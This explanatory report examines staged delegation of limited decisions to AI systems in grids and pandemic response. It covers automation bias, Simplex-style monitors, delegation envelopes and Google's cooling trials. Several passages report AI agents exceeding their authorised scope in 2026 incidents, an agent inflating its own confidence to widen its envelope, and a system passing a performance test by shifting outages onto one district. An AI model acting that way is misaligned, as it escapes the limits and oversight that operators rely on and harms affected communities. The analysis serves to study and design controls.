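# Delegating limited decisions to audited AI systems in pandemic response and power grids: when to extend their authority and how to withdraw it

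## Decisions and levels of authority in grids and public health

Staged delegation is a proposal for how public services should hand decisions to AI systems. A system starts as an adviser, gains the power to make a limited decision itself only after passing a test that people wrote in advance, and loses that power when it fails. Electricity grids and epidemic response are good test cases because both already take advice from AI and a bad decision in either can kill people. No grid operator or health authority appears to run the whole scheme, but some have run parts of it, often with automation much older and simpler than modern AI. Any argument for the whole scheme therefore has to draw on those parts.

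### Keeping a grid in balance

The wires of a grid store almost no energy. Generators have to put in, moment by moment, what customers take out, and the state of that balance shows in one number, the frequency of the alternating current. Operators hold it near 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America and near 50 in Europe. When demand outruns supply, the turbines slow down and frequency falls. When demand suddenly disappears, frequency rises. EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* describes a case of sudden disappearance, in which data-centre load dropped off the grid, frequency and voltage climbed, and operators had to act to restore normal conditions. (NERC is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the reliability rules for the continent's grids.)

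When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls at a rate that depends on the size of the loss and the energy stored in the spinning machines. Engineers estimate the initial rate as f × ΔP / (2 × H × S), where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the power lost, S is the total capacity of the machines running, and H is the number of seconds for which their energy of motion could supply their full output. Suppose a 60-hertz grid has 60 gigawatts of machines running and an H of 4 seconds, and it loses 3 gigawatts of generation. Frequency starts to fall at 60 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 60), or 0.375 hertz a second. If nothing responded, it would pass 59.5 hertz, a typical point at which relays begin to disconnect customers, in about 1.3 seconds. That is too fast for people to do anything useful, so automatic controls on the generators respond first and people act afterwards.

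People in control rooms mostly make slower decisions. They adjust the output of power stations every few minutes, decide hours or days ahead which stations should be ready to run, and approve maintenance weeks ahead. In the United States, reliability coordinators have the ultimate authority over reliability and stability, while independent system operators run the energy markets that keep costs down (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*). About 140 primary and backup transmission control centres process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds.

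Besides keeping supply and demand in balance, operators run the grid so that it could lose any one line, transformer or generator and stay within its limits. Engineers call this rule N-1. Software repeatedly simulates the possible single failures, and if one would overload a line, the operator shifts generation in advance. After a real failure, the grid may be unable to survive another one, and operators typically have half an hour or less to make it safe again. The last resort is load shedding, which means deliberately cutting power to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Relays do this in a fraction of a second when frequency collapses. When a shortage builds over hours, operators order it and local utilities choose whom to cut and for how long.

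### Decisions in an epidemic

A health agency has to infer the state of an epidemic from partial and late reports, because it has no equivalent of the frequency meter. Surveillance, the daily search for unusual illness in hospital records, laboratory results and news, therefore comes before every other decision. There are usually fewer tests than people who might be infected, so the agency has to choose, often daily, where to send them. It also divides scarce supplies among hospitals and regions, within days for ventilators or antiviral drugs in a surge and over weeks for a vaccine campaign. Travel rules may have to be decided within days at the start of an outbreak and reviewed every week or two after that. They restrict people's liberty, and the law normally leaves them to ministers or senior officials.

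These decisions allow more time than a falling frequency does, but cases grow during any delay. If cases double every three days, an agency that waits a week to act will face about five times as many. A grid operator sees the effect of an order within seconds or minutes, while an official who changes a travel rule must wait for infections to incubate, people to seek tests and laboratories to report. Two weeks can easily pass before the data show whether the change worked. A system that adjusts batteries could therefore build up a record of thousands of decisions before the first result came in for a system that advises on travel.

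### Four levels of authority

A system's level of authority is how much it may do without a person's involvement. The table gives one example for each sector. The examples for approval and veto are invented, and the others are real.

| Level of authority | In a grid | In an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| It advises | A forecast of how much charge batteries hold appears on an operator's screen | An alert tells epidemiologists that fever cases are rising in one county |
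| It acts after approval | Software prepares an order to raise a generator's output and sends it when the operator accepts | Software drafts the week's shipments of antivirals, which leave when an official signs |
| It acts unless vetoed | Software announces a change in a battery's charging and makes it five minutes later if no operator objects | Software assigns the next day's tests to clinics, and the plan takes effect at midnight if no official objects |
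| It acts alone within limits | A remedial action scheme, automatic equipment that disconnects generators or customers when it detects a set condition | Greece's border-testing system of 2020, which selected arriving travellers for testing |

Moving from approval to veto is a significant change because an AI system's decision then goes ahead if a distracted operator fails to respond, whereas under an approval rule it would have been blocked. This difference matters most in emergencies, when control rooms and health agencies are most distracted.

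A level also applies to a particular decision rather than to a whole machine. The same program might act alone when it changes a battery's output by a few megawatts but only advise on load shedding. A higher level does not imply more sophisticated software. Remedial action schemes have the highest level in the table, yet they follow fixed logic that engineers wrote and involve no learning.

The electricity industry has no settled scale of this kind for AI. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, has started a project to write one. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the project, SAFERai.power, is at an early stage and is meant to produce a risk framework that covers autonomy levels, guardrails and tiers of use, along with templates for documenting a system's risks. NERC and two large American grid operators, MISO and PJM,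 are among the founding members.

### What AI does in both sectors

Grid operators use AI to advise their staff. A typical example is a maintenance pilot at the California Independent System Operator, which runs the transmission grid for most of the state. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes the project. Owners of lines and power stations ask the operator for permission to take equipment out of service, and staff check every request because wrong or incomplete data can cause trouble in real time. The volume of requests is high and peaks in spring and autumn. The pilot tool, OATI Genie, uses a large language model that looks up past requests and operating procedures before it answers. It is meant to flag anomalies in new requests, identify the transmission paths they affect, and recommend next steps. An engineer could ask it which requests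 might limit a particular path tomorrow. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan call the tool a co-pilot but write that operators "will retain final decision authority". They describe no way for it to grant or refuse a request, so it has the lowest level of authority.

The same goes for eGridGPT, a generative AI system for control rooms developed by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies). By June 2026 it had an alarm dashboard, which *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presented as a way to give operators real-time guidance and put raw data in context. The system runs on local machines because utilities bound by NERC's security standards avoid the cloud. Choi acknowledged three obstacles. Confidentiality agreements keep developers from getting the data they need for training, the models are probabilistic while the grid obeys physical laws, and extreme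 events may be unlike anything in the training data.

Texas uses AI more in daily operations but gives it no more authority. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load, for more than 27 million customers. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a tool already in use that forecasts the charge in the grid's batteries and the consumption of large flexible loads, meaning big customers who can change their consumption quickly. It averages the results of seven kinds of model to forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, as well as a day and a week ahead. ERCOT is also developing a detector for false electricity prices, most of which come from bad input data. It mentions large language models that would recommend emergency actions, including load shedding, only as a possibility. These models would only advise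 operators, and ERCOT lists their lack of safety guardrails and poor grasp of physical principles among the reasons for caution.

Much of the rest is research. AZoM's *PNNL Launches AI Initiative to Strengthen National Power Grid Security* reports that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has set up a programme whose AI could help operators decide where to send electricity and which parts of the grid to isolate. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is paying for tools to support operators in real time.

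AI already acts alone on the customers' side of the meter. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes systems that automatically adjust the heating and cooling of commercial buildings, and others that shift electricity use to cheaper hours. Each system controls only a building or an appliance, but thousands of them acting together would change the demand that grid operators have to meet, even though the operators never delegated those decisions.

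In public health, AI is mainly used to find signals in more material than people could read, and the systems described here all have an advisory role. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects de-identified patient data from thousands of emergency departments and uses machine learning to look for patterns in symptoms that may point to an outbreak. Another tool, NewsScape, uses language models to extract key facts from the news and can process about 8,000 articles a day, according to CDC's *Using AI To Improve Public Health Efficiency and Response Readiness*. The World Health Organization (WHO) does similar work globally with Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security* reports that more than 110 member states use the system. A new version with built-in AI reached users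 at the end of September 2025, according to EIOS. The next month, the WHO Hub for Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence in Berlin showed a prototype simulator for pandemic decisions, according to its *Launch of EIOS v.2 and the Pandemic Simulator Prototype* (2025).

CDC counted 103 AI uses at the end of 2025, and FedScoop reports that almost a tenth of the agency's uses that year were agentic, meaning that the tool can carry out specific tasks by itself. But the levels in the table concern only authority over decisions such as who gets a test or a vaccine, which is different from the freedom to gather and summarise research without supervision.

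A system that "advises" on a large volume of material still decides what people will never see. If a program reads 8,000 articles and passes 50 to an epidemiologist (the 50 is invented), the epidemiologist decides what to do about those 50, but the program has already ruled out the other 7,950. A tool that checks maintenance requests does the same once staff stop reading the requests it does not flag. An agency that regards its system as only an adviser may never measure how often these decisions are wrong.

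### The operator's final input

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, NERC saw a rush of research and new products at a time when the power system was growing more complicated. The paper distinguishes three modes of use. In active control, software operates equipment; as a co-pilot, it proposes actions to the operator; and in decision support, it supplies information and leaves the operator to work out what to do. These modes correspond only roughly to the four levels, and their names need care because the "co-pilot" in the California pilot mostly does what NERC would call decision support.

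NERC's view is that the operator should have the final input. This is a sensible starting point, because operators answer for the grid, know things that are missing from the data, and can refuse an instruction that makes no physical sense. But NERC also warns that approval can become a habit, which is a serious problem for its position. Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations in a twelve-hour shift and two are wrong. Even an operator with no other work has only 3.6 minutes for each, and accepting is the right response to 198 of them. After weeks of this, almost anyone would start accepting recommendations without checking them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A system that formally needs approval then acts alone in practice, without the limits an engineer would have insisted on if it had been openly allowed to do so.

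The opposite objection is that some events leave no time for any human input. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) summarises a May 2026 guideline in which NERC reports that large customers have cut their demand, and set off rapid oscillations, within seconds, with "little to no room for real-time response by system operators". NERC considered the matter urgent enough to issue a formal alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), distributed on 4 May. The alert seeks what NERC calls essential actions from registered companies, whereas an earlier alert had recommended practices.

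The objection is right that something other than a person must act in those seconds. That is not in itself a reason to use an AI system, because relays and remedial action schemes have done such work with fixed rules for decades. Fixed rules fail in events their designers did not foresee. A system that learns might do better in such events, but its past record is least informative there. In public health the argument from speed is even weaker, because hardly any decisions have to be made within seconds. Volume is a better argument there, since no staff could sort the reports of thousands of emergency departments by hand every day.

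Fast events do change how people can exercise final input. People can exercise it at the moment of action or beforehand, when they set what a system may do, in what conditions and how much of it. For anything that happens in two seconds, they can only exercise it beforehand. Staged delegation therefore requires working out what people would need to know before they set such limits, and before they loosen them.

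### The case for staged delegation

RAND researchers modelled one bitterly cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. AI that shifted demand to other hours improved reserves but hardly changed prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. These results come from a model of a single week, and they vary a good deal between uses, which is a reason to grant authority separately for each use. If an agency keeps every system as an adviser, it forgoes such gains, and its staff may approve recommendations out of habit instead of checking them. Handing over whole functions at once means relying on performance that nobody has measured. Staged delegation is supposed to be better than either approach, but this depends on five premises.

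1. *The decision can be bounded.* An agency must be able to fix the permitted actions, conditions, size and duration in advance, and enforce them from outside the system. The doubt is whether bounded actions have bounded effects. In a recent working paper RAND's researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid and raised the number of operators who had AI. Overall performance began to slip. Operators with AI chose from a much wider menu of moves, and those without it struggled to interpret the moves and respond. Nothing in this result requires any one system to have broken a limit. It comes from a simulation, but the worry is general: limits on each system do not add up to a limit on all of them together.

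2. *Measured performance predicts future performance.* Authority granted on a record is only as good as the record's bearing on next month. Conditions change, and past data then become a poor guide, a problem that statisticians call distribution shift. A new virus can do this to a health model overnight. ERCOT adds a separate deep-learning forecast for some extreme weather, which suggests that its engineers do not expect the everyday models to be enough on the days that matter most. Rare failures make the doubt worse. A year without a disaster is weak evidence about a disaster that comes once in twenty years.

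3. *Someone will notice failure in time.* It is easy to assume that a wrong decision will announce itself. In the Texas market some pricing errors could remain undetected for more than six months, by ERCOT's own account, and that was under a conventional rule-based check on data that people had every reason to watch. An epidemic adds a trap of its own. If a system chooses where to test, it also chooses where infections can be found, and a region that it wrongly ignores will look healthy because nobody tests there.

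4. *Authority can be taken back at a tolerable cost.* Switching a system off is usually simple. The hard part is the fallback, the person, rule or simpler controller that takes over. An agency is most likely to withdraw authority in an emergency, when conditions have moved outside those in which it allowed the system to act, and its staff will then receive the work at the moment when they have least attention to spare. They may also have lost the skill to do it. And withdrawal works only forwards. It stops the next bad decision and leaves the power cut or the missed outbreak where it was.

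5. *The gains do not come from shifting harm onto particular groups.* RAND raises the possibility that an AI system would divert energy from older, less efficient homes if that maximised the grid's performance. Load shedding shows how an average can hide it. Imagine ten districts that each use 100 megawatts, and twenty evenings a year on which the operator must cut 100 megawatts. Under rotation each district loses power twice. A system that minimises economic loss will find the district with the least business activity and cut it all twenty times. The total power cut is the same and the measured cost is lower, so the system passes its performance test and qualifies for more authority. Only a distributional check, a count of which groups receive the benefits and which bear the burdens, would bring the twenty evenings to light.

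## Bounded decisions: limits the system cannot exceed

The first premise of staged delegation is that an agency can bound a decision by setting limits in advance and enforcing them from outside the AI system. Setting the limits mostly requires careful drafting, but enforcing them is an engineering problem that control engineers have worked on for about thirty years.

### The parts of a bounded decision

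The table lists limits for two invented systems. One controls a battery that can charge or discharge at up to 20 megawatts, and the other divides each day's tests among a region's clinics.

| Part | Battery | Clinic tests |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Charge, discharge or stay idle | Move tests between clinics that are already open |
| Operating envelope | Frequency between 59.95 and 60.05 hertz, charge between 20% and 80%, all meters reporting | Laboratory results arriving within two days, weekly cases less than double last week's |
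| Size | At most 20 megawatts either way | At most 10% of any clinic's usual supply |
| Rate of change | At most 2 megawatts a minute | At most 3% of a clinic's usual supply a day |
| Duration | Four hours, unless an operator renews it | Two weeks, unless an official renews it |
| Left to a person | Load shedding, repairs, requests from neighbouring grids | Opening or closing a clinic, any unfamiliar disease |

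The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which the system may act. Outside it, control passes to the fallback. The size limit caps the total effect, while the limit on the rate of change gives people and equipment time to react. The time limit ends the system's authority if an agency forgets to review the arrangement.

In symbols, the system may carry out action a at time t only if

a ∈ P, x ∈ E, |a| ≤ M, |a − a′| ≤ r × Δt and t ≤ T

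Here P is the set of permitted actions, x is the current state of the grid or epidemic, and E is the operating envelope. M is the maximum size, a′ the previous action, r the maximum rate of change, Δt the time since the previous action, and T the time the authority expires. If any condition fails, the system must not act.

Designers also have to decide what the system does when its limits rule out every action, because a machine that is already running cannot always do nothing. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI system for cooling large buildings. Its limits sometimes conflicted so that no action was permitted, and it then handed control back to the building's ordinary controller.

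### Permission and consequences

Most entries in the table restrict what a system does, but not what happens as a result. Suppose a town uses 99 megawatts and receives them over two lines, each able to carry 100. It can lose either line and keep its power, as the N-1 rule requires. Then the battery in the town starts to charge at 2 megawatts. Its limits allow this, and each line still carries only 50.5 megawatts. But if lightning knocks out one line, the other has to carry 101. If its protective relay disconnects it above 100, the whole town loses power, though real lines can usually carry a small overload for a while, which would give operators some time to react. Although the battery stayed within its limits, its 2 megawatts of charging turned a harmless fault into a blackout about fifty times that size.

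A limit on the outcome, for example that the town must always be able to survive the loss of one line, is an obvious remedy and worth having, but it is much harder to guarantee than a limit on actions. Luo and colleagues had to satisfy 59 limits on their system's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, such as water temperatures. They could guarantee the 59 because the software never sent a forbidden setting. For the other 24, the system had to predict how the building would respond, and the weather could make those predictions wrong. The ordinary controller sometimes broke the limits on measurements too.

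According to Luo and colleagues, building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was unacceptable but struggled to list every unacceptable situation in advance, which nobody had asked them to do before. Some of the limits were too tight, which the team discovered when the ordinary controller took sensible actions that the AI system was forbidden to take. An agency should therefore expect its first list to forbid some useful actions and miss some dangerous ones.

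### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, offer a more general definition, written for agentic AI programs, or agents. They call the set of actions that an agent may take without asking its "delegation envelope". (An operating envelope, by contrast, is a range of conditions.) They define it as

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

A is the set of actions available to the agent, and ∧ means "and". An action belongs to D if it fits the agent's assigned task (σ), rests on information the agent may use (ε), follows a permitted procedure (π), and lies within the authority of the agent's role (ι). The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and must refer the matter to a person or refrain outside it. In the paper's example, an agent that rebooks business trips may reserve a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more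 than 200, but it must refer any international trip to a person.

These tests are often uncertain, because the agent may have to infer from ordinary language what its task is. Armesto and Kolb therefore give a second version, in which an action belongs to the envelope only if

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) is the severity of the action, and the required probability α never falls as severity rises. The exact shape of α is left open, but a simple cost comparison suggests one. Suppose asking a person costs c, an unauthorised action costs H, and the probability that the action passes all four tests is p. Acting without asking is worthwhile if (1 − p) × H is no more than c, which means that p must be at least 1 − c/H. If asking costs $50 and an unauthorised action costs $5,000, p must be at least 99%. If the unauthorised action would cost $50 million, p must be at least 99.9999%.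 Nobody could check such a figure without millions of comparable cases, so in practice severe actions should go to a person.

The second version has a serious weakness if the agent estimates the probability itself, because an overconfident agent will grant itself a larger envelope. A fixed limit in megawatts is cruder but avoids this problem.

Armesto and Kolb also point out that steps that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable together. A company may let the same person draft payments and approve them, yet forbid them to do both for one payment. Ten permitted changes of 2 megawatts can take the battery from idle to full output in ten minutes. A bound therefore needs to limit running totals and sequences as well as single steps. Their paper is purely conceptual, and it provides useful definitions but no new data or evidence that such envelopes work. Armesto and Kolb are both executives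 of a company that develops agent software.

### Enforcement outside the model

An agency could train an AI system to respect its limits or state them in its instructions, but these methods only make violations less likely, not impossible. AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, including one involving the Australian Medicare portal. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These general-purpose systems have many more possible actions than a battery controller, so their failures are weak evidence of how often a narrow controller would break its limits. They are more relevant to the language-model agents that some agencies are starting to use.

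A narrow controller can also fail by acting on its own prediction errors. The cooling controller built by Luo and colleagues generates up to 100,000 possible settings every five minutes, predicts the energy use of each, and usually picks the one with the best score. If the model greatly underestimates the energy use of even one setting, the search will tend to pick that setting. In early versions of the model, the predictions often did not depend on the settings at all. A safety check that used the same model would repeat its errors, so the final check has to rely on something else.

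A small program in the equipment that converts the battery's current could enforce the limit by refusing any command above 20 megawatts. The AI system must have no password or connection that would let it change that program, since otherwise the limit would still depend on the AI system's behaviour. According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), the EU AI Act similarly calls, where relevant, for built-in constraints that a high-risk system cannot override.

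### A simple controller that supervises a complex one

A fixed cap on output is easy to enforce but does nothing about outcomes. For those, engineers use run-time assurance, in which a simple controller stands ready to take over from a complex one. The best-known design is called Simplex. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about twenty years earlier. At every time step it works as follows:

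1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody fully understands, proposes an action.
2. A monitor measures the state of the equipment and calculates the worst state it could reach before the next check if the action went ahead.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the equipment safe from that worst state, the action goes ahead.
4. If it could not, the simple controller takes over immediately. It stays in charge until the equipment is well within its limits again.

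Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switching rule and the simple controller, but they can leave the complex controller unverified. This is the design's main attraction for AI, because it is usually impractical to prove that a large neural network will always behave well.

The third step is to check whether the equipment is recoverable, which is a stricter test than whether it is safe at the moment. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour is undamaged ten metres from a wall, but it cannot stop in time. The switch has to happen while there is still enough room to brake. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to ensure this, which is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on the length of a time step and the fastest rate at which the state can change. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, is more cautious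 and checks that the robot will remain safe for the next two intervals.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied the design to a simulated microgrid, a small electricity network with its own solar panels, diesel generator and battery. A neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels, with a conventional controller in reserve. The switching rule uses a function h of the network's state that is negative in every unsafe state. The researchers proved that a positive h cannot become negative while the conventional controller is running. The monitor estimates what h will be one step later, subtracts the largest possible error in the estimate, and switches to the conventional controller if the result is zero or less. It also switches if any measurement comes within one step of its limit.

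To test the rule, the researchers replaced the neural network with a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched after 127.4 steps on average, about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have crossed its limit after 130.2 steps. The rule therefore acted in time without switching much too early. With the properly trained neural network and the microgrid connected to the main grid, the voltage reached its target in 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the conventional controller, and the monitor never intervened.

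These results come from a simulator, and the proof depends on the accuracy of the mathematical model of the microgrid. Damare and colleagues also left out runs in which the battery changed between charging and discharging, because this changes the equations. The proof would have to cover such changes before an operator could rely on it for an ordinary grid battery. More generally, a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers know the region from which the simple controller can recover (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). The switch comes too late if they overestimate this region, and the complex controller rarely runs if they underestimate it.

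### A worked example with a battery

Suppose the battery shares a line with a wind farm, and the line must never carry more than 50 megawatts. The AI system may raise the battery's output by at most 2 megawatts a minute, and the wind farm's output can rise by 3, so the flow on the line can grow by 5 megawatts a minute. The monitor checks once a minute, its readings are half a minute old, and the simple controller needs half a minute to take over.

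In the worst case, the flow passes the switching point just after a reading. The next reading comes a minute later, the monitor receives it half a minute after that, and the simple controller acts after another half-minute. In those two minutes the flow can rise by 10 megawatts, so the monitor has to switch at 40 megawatts to protect a limit of 50.

This is enough only if the simple controller can cut the battery's output faster than the wind farm's output rises. If it can cut 4 megawatts a minute, the flow will fall. If it can cut only 2, the flow will keep rising by 1 megawatt a minute after the switch, and a margin of 10 megawatts will not protect the line. Designers therefore have to choose this fallback controller before they set the limits.

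In this example, the operator can also reduce the margin from 10 megawatts to 8 by letting the AI system change output by only 1 megawatt a minute. Shortening the delays helps much more. If the monitor checks every six seconds and the other two delays fall to three seconds each, the total delay is 12 seconds and the margin is 1 megawatt. The AI system could then stay in charge up to 49 megawatts.

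Control should not return to the AI system as soon as the flow drops below 40 megawatts, or it might switch back and forth every minute. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends waiting until the simple controller has stabilised the equipment. An operator who wants at least three minutes between switches would have to wait until the flow fell to 25 megawatts, because the flow could grow by 15 megawatts in that time. Damare and colleagues chose a looser rule for their microgrid because such a strict one might keep the simple controller in control longer than necessary.

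By the same arithmetic, this design suits epidemics badly. If infections double every three days and the data are two weeks late, infections can grow about 25-fold before anyone sees the change. To keep a region below 10,000 infections, a monitor would have to switch to the fallback when the data showed about 400, and even that assumes the fallback works at once, which no health agency's does. An agency can limit how many tests a system moves, but it can guarantee little about the epidemic's course.

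### Google's data-centre cooling

Google gave an AI system direct control of its data centres' cooling equipment in stages. It began applying machine learning to its data centres in 2014, and researchers from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, joined about two years later. Together they trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. Some networks predicted power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy used by its computers. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommended settings within operating limits.

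Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, reported a live test in which the system consistently cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. This reduced the building's overall energy overhead by 15%. The overhead rose again immediately when staff turned the recommendations off. Google had started with 1% of its servers and planned to cover all its data centres the following year, according to ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI*. At this stage the system only made recommendations, and managers decided whether to carry them out, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

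The staff prompted the next step by telling DeepMind that they had learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the work over more machines, but that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. In August 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the system now controlled the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it received a snapshot of the plant, chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy use and sent them to the data centre.

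They listed eight safeguards:

- The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- Two separate layers check every action, first against the operators' list of limits and then against limits in the local control system.
- Software continuously monitors the plant for violations.
- The AI system in the cloud and the plant communicate constantly.
- If the AI system violates a limit, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state.
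- The transfer is gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
- Conventional rules take over when the AI system is off.
- Staff can override it at any time.

The local check is particularly important because it prevents a mistake in the cloud from widening the limits at the plant. The automatic switch and the conventional rules resemble Simplex, though Gamble and Gao do not claim a mathematical proof of safety.

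Google and DeepMind reported that efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when direct control began and about 30% better nine months later. They had deliberately kept the system within a narrow range, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen it as the technology matured. The drop from 40% to 30% does not show how much the narrow range reduced savings, because the two figures come from different measurements. The companies produced both figures themselves. Their 2018 announcement does not mention how often the safeguards had to intervene.

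During a tornado watch, the AI system at a data centre in the American Midwest chose settings that staff found counterintuitive but that proved, on closer inspection, to be right for saving energy in those conditions, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018). The example shows a limit of human override, because staff cannot tell at a glance which surprising actions to stop. Preventing harmful actions therefore depends more on the automatic limits.

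DeepMind and Google then worked with Trane, a provider of building management systems, on the two trials that Luo and colleagues describe. One took place at a university and the other in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The system used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its actions. It took over from each building's ordinary controller on alternate days for three months, and saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. It saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, because the machines were near full capacity and it had few options. The average savings are therefore too high an estimate of its value on the days when cooling matters most.

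The system was deliberately made easier to stop than to restart. It lost control automatically if it broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action, and either company could also turn it off by hand. A person then had to flip a switch before it could resume. This is a sensible default for any agency, because a needless interruption wastes only a little energy, while an automatic restart could repeat the fault.

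It is unclear how much of this is still in use. Latitude Media's *How Google's data centers are bending the efficiency curve* mentions AI models that fine-tune cooling, which suggests that Google still uses AI for cooling but does not establish that the 2018 system is still running. Gao now runs Phaidra, a company that uses reinforcement learning to control industrial plants directly, as he explains in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the building trials as two field experiments, not as a lasting rollout. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may have little relevance to an operator's own site, although the industry still cites Google's 40%.

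The case is good evidence that an organisation can move an AI system from advice to direct control while keeping the limits outside the system. It is weaker evidence for public services, because Google owned the equipment, could measure the results within minutes, and would itself have borne the consequences of most mistakes.

### Conditions nobody listed

People set bounds in advance, but crises tend to involve things that nobody listed. Sharma and Pursiainen call this the problem of systemic surprise. They argue that AI systems can handle variation that resembles their training data, but that some crises involve risks nobody has imagined, and a small failure in one network can spread to others. A system may freeze, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically in truly new conditions. They conclude that neither full automation nor a simple human override is enough.

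One reply is that a bound has to list only the conditions in which the system may act. Everything else is outside it, so the bound does not have to list crises. The battery's limits do not mention earthquakes, cyberattacks or solar storms, but if any of these pushes the frequency below 59.95 hertz, the AI system loses control of the battery. Sharma and Pursiainen accept a version of this. They would let AI act alone on tasks such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, require approval for restoring service after a failure, and leave crisis management to people who set the goals and limits.

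The reply works only if the crisis changes something the monitor measures. Luo and colleagues found sensors that had drifted, jumped or stuck at one value. A frequency meter stuck at 60 hertz would show a normal reading while the grid collapsed. Health systems face a worse version of this problem, because a count of fever cases will look normal during an outbreak of a new disease that causes no fever. More measurements help, but they also produce more false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 20 independent measurements every five minutes, and each is within its normal range 99.9% of the time. At least one will be outside its range in about 2% of checks, which means nearly six handovers a day. Staff would soon ask for wider limits, which would miss more real crises.

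The fallback also has to suit the crisis. If the battery shut down whenever frequency fell below 59.95 hertz, it would withdraw up to 20 megawatts just when the grid was short of power, and a hundred batteries with the same rule would withdraw up to 2,000 megawatts. A better fallback is a fixed rule that raises the battery's output as frequency falls. Engineers can specify this rule because they know that a grid short of power needs more output, whatever caused the shortage. In an epidemic caused by an unfamiliar virus, nobody may know whether it is safer to send more tests to the cities or to the border. The system can still hand the decision to a person, who will be under strain and may have no better information. For such decisions, a bound limits the damage the system can do before the handover, but it cannot supply a safe choice afterwards.

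## Measuring performance against the method it would replace

The second premise of staged delegation is that measured performance predicts future performance. An agency first has to decide what to measure. It needs to know whether the AI system would get better results than the rule already in use, and by how much. Demonstrated performance is a measured difference between the two when they have the same resources and face the same conditions:

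D = V(AI system) − V(current rule)

V is whatever result the agency cares about, such as the number of infected travellers found with 1,000 tests or the amount of wind power a grid uses.

Developers often report accuracy on past data instead, because it is easier to measure. For example, *Differentiating behavioral impact with or without vaccination certification under mass vaccination* presents an epidemic model whose forecasts of quarantined cases in Greece over two weeks of December 2021 were wrong by about 3.2% on average. A health minister could not tell from that figure whether decisions based on the forecasts would be better than the ones she already makes.

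When an event is rare, accuracy can be a misleading measure of performance. About 2 in 1,000 of the travellers Greece tested at its borders in the summer of 2020 were infected, so a program that declared every traveller healthy would have been right about 99.8% of the time without finding any infections. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues met this problem when they designed the Greek system, as they describe in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. They compared two estimates of the infection rate among travellers from each country, the share of recent tests that were positive and a constant zero. Zero had the smaller average squared error, because the share of positive tests fluctuates widely when few people arrive from a country. But estimating zero for every country doesn't help officials choose whom to test.

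Agreement with experts has a different flaw as a measure of performance. If a system makes the same choice as an experienced official 95% of the time, it can do better or worse than the official only in the other 5% of cases, and the agreement rate does not show which choice was right in those cases.

### Four kinds of evidence

An agency can estimate the difference between two rules through back-testing, simulation, shadow mode or randomised live use. The evidence gets stronger roughly in that order.

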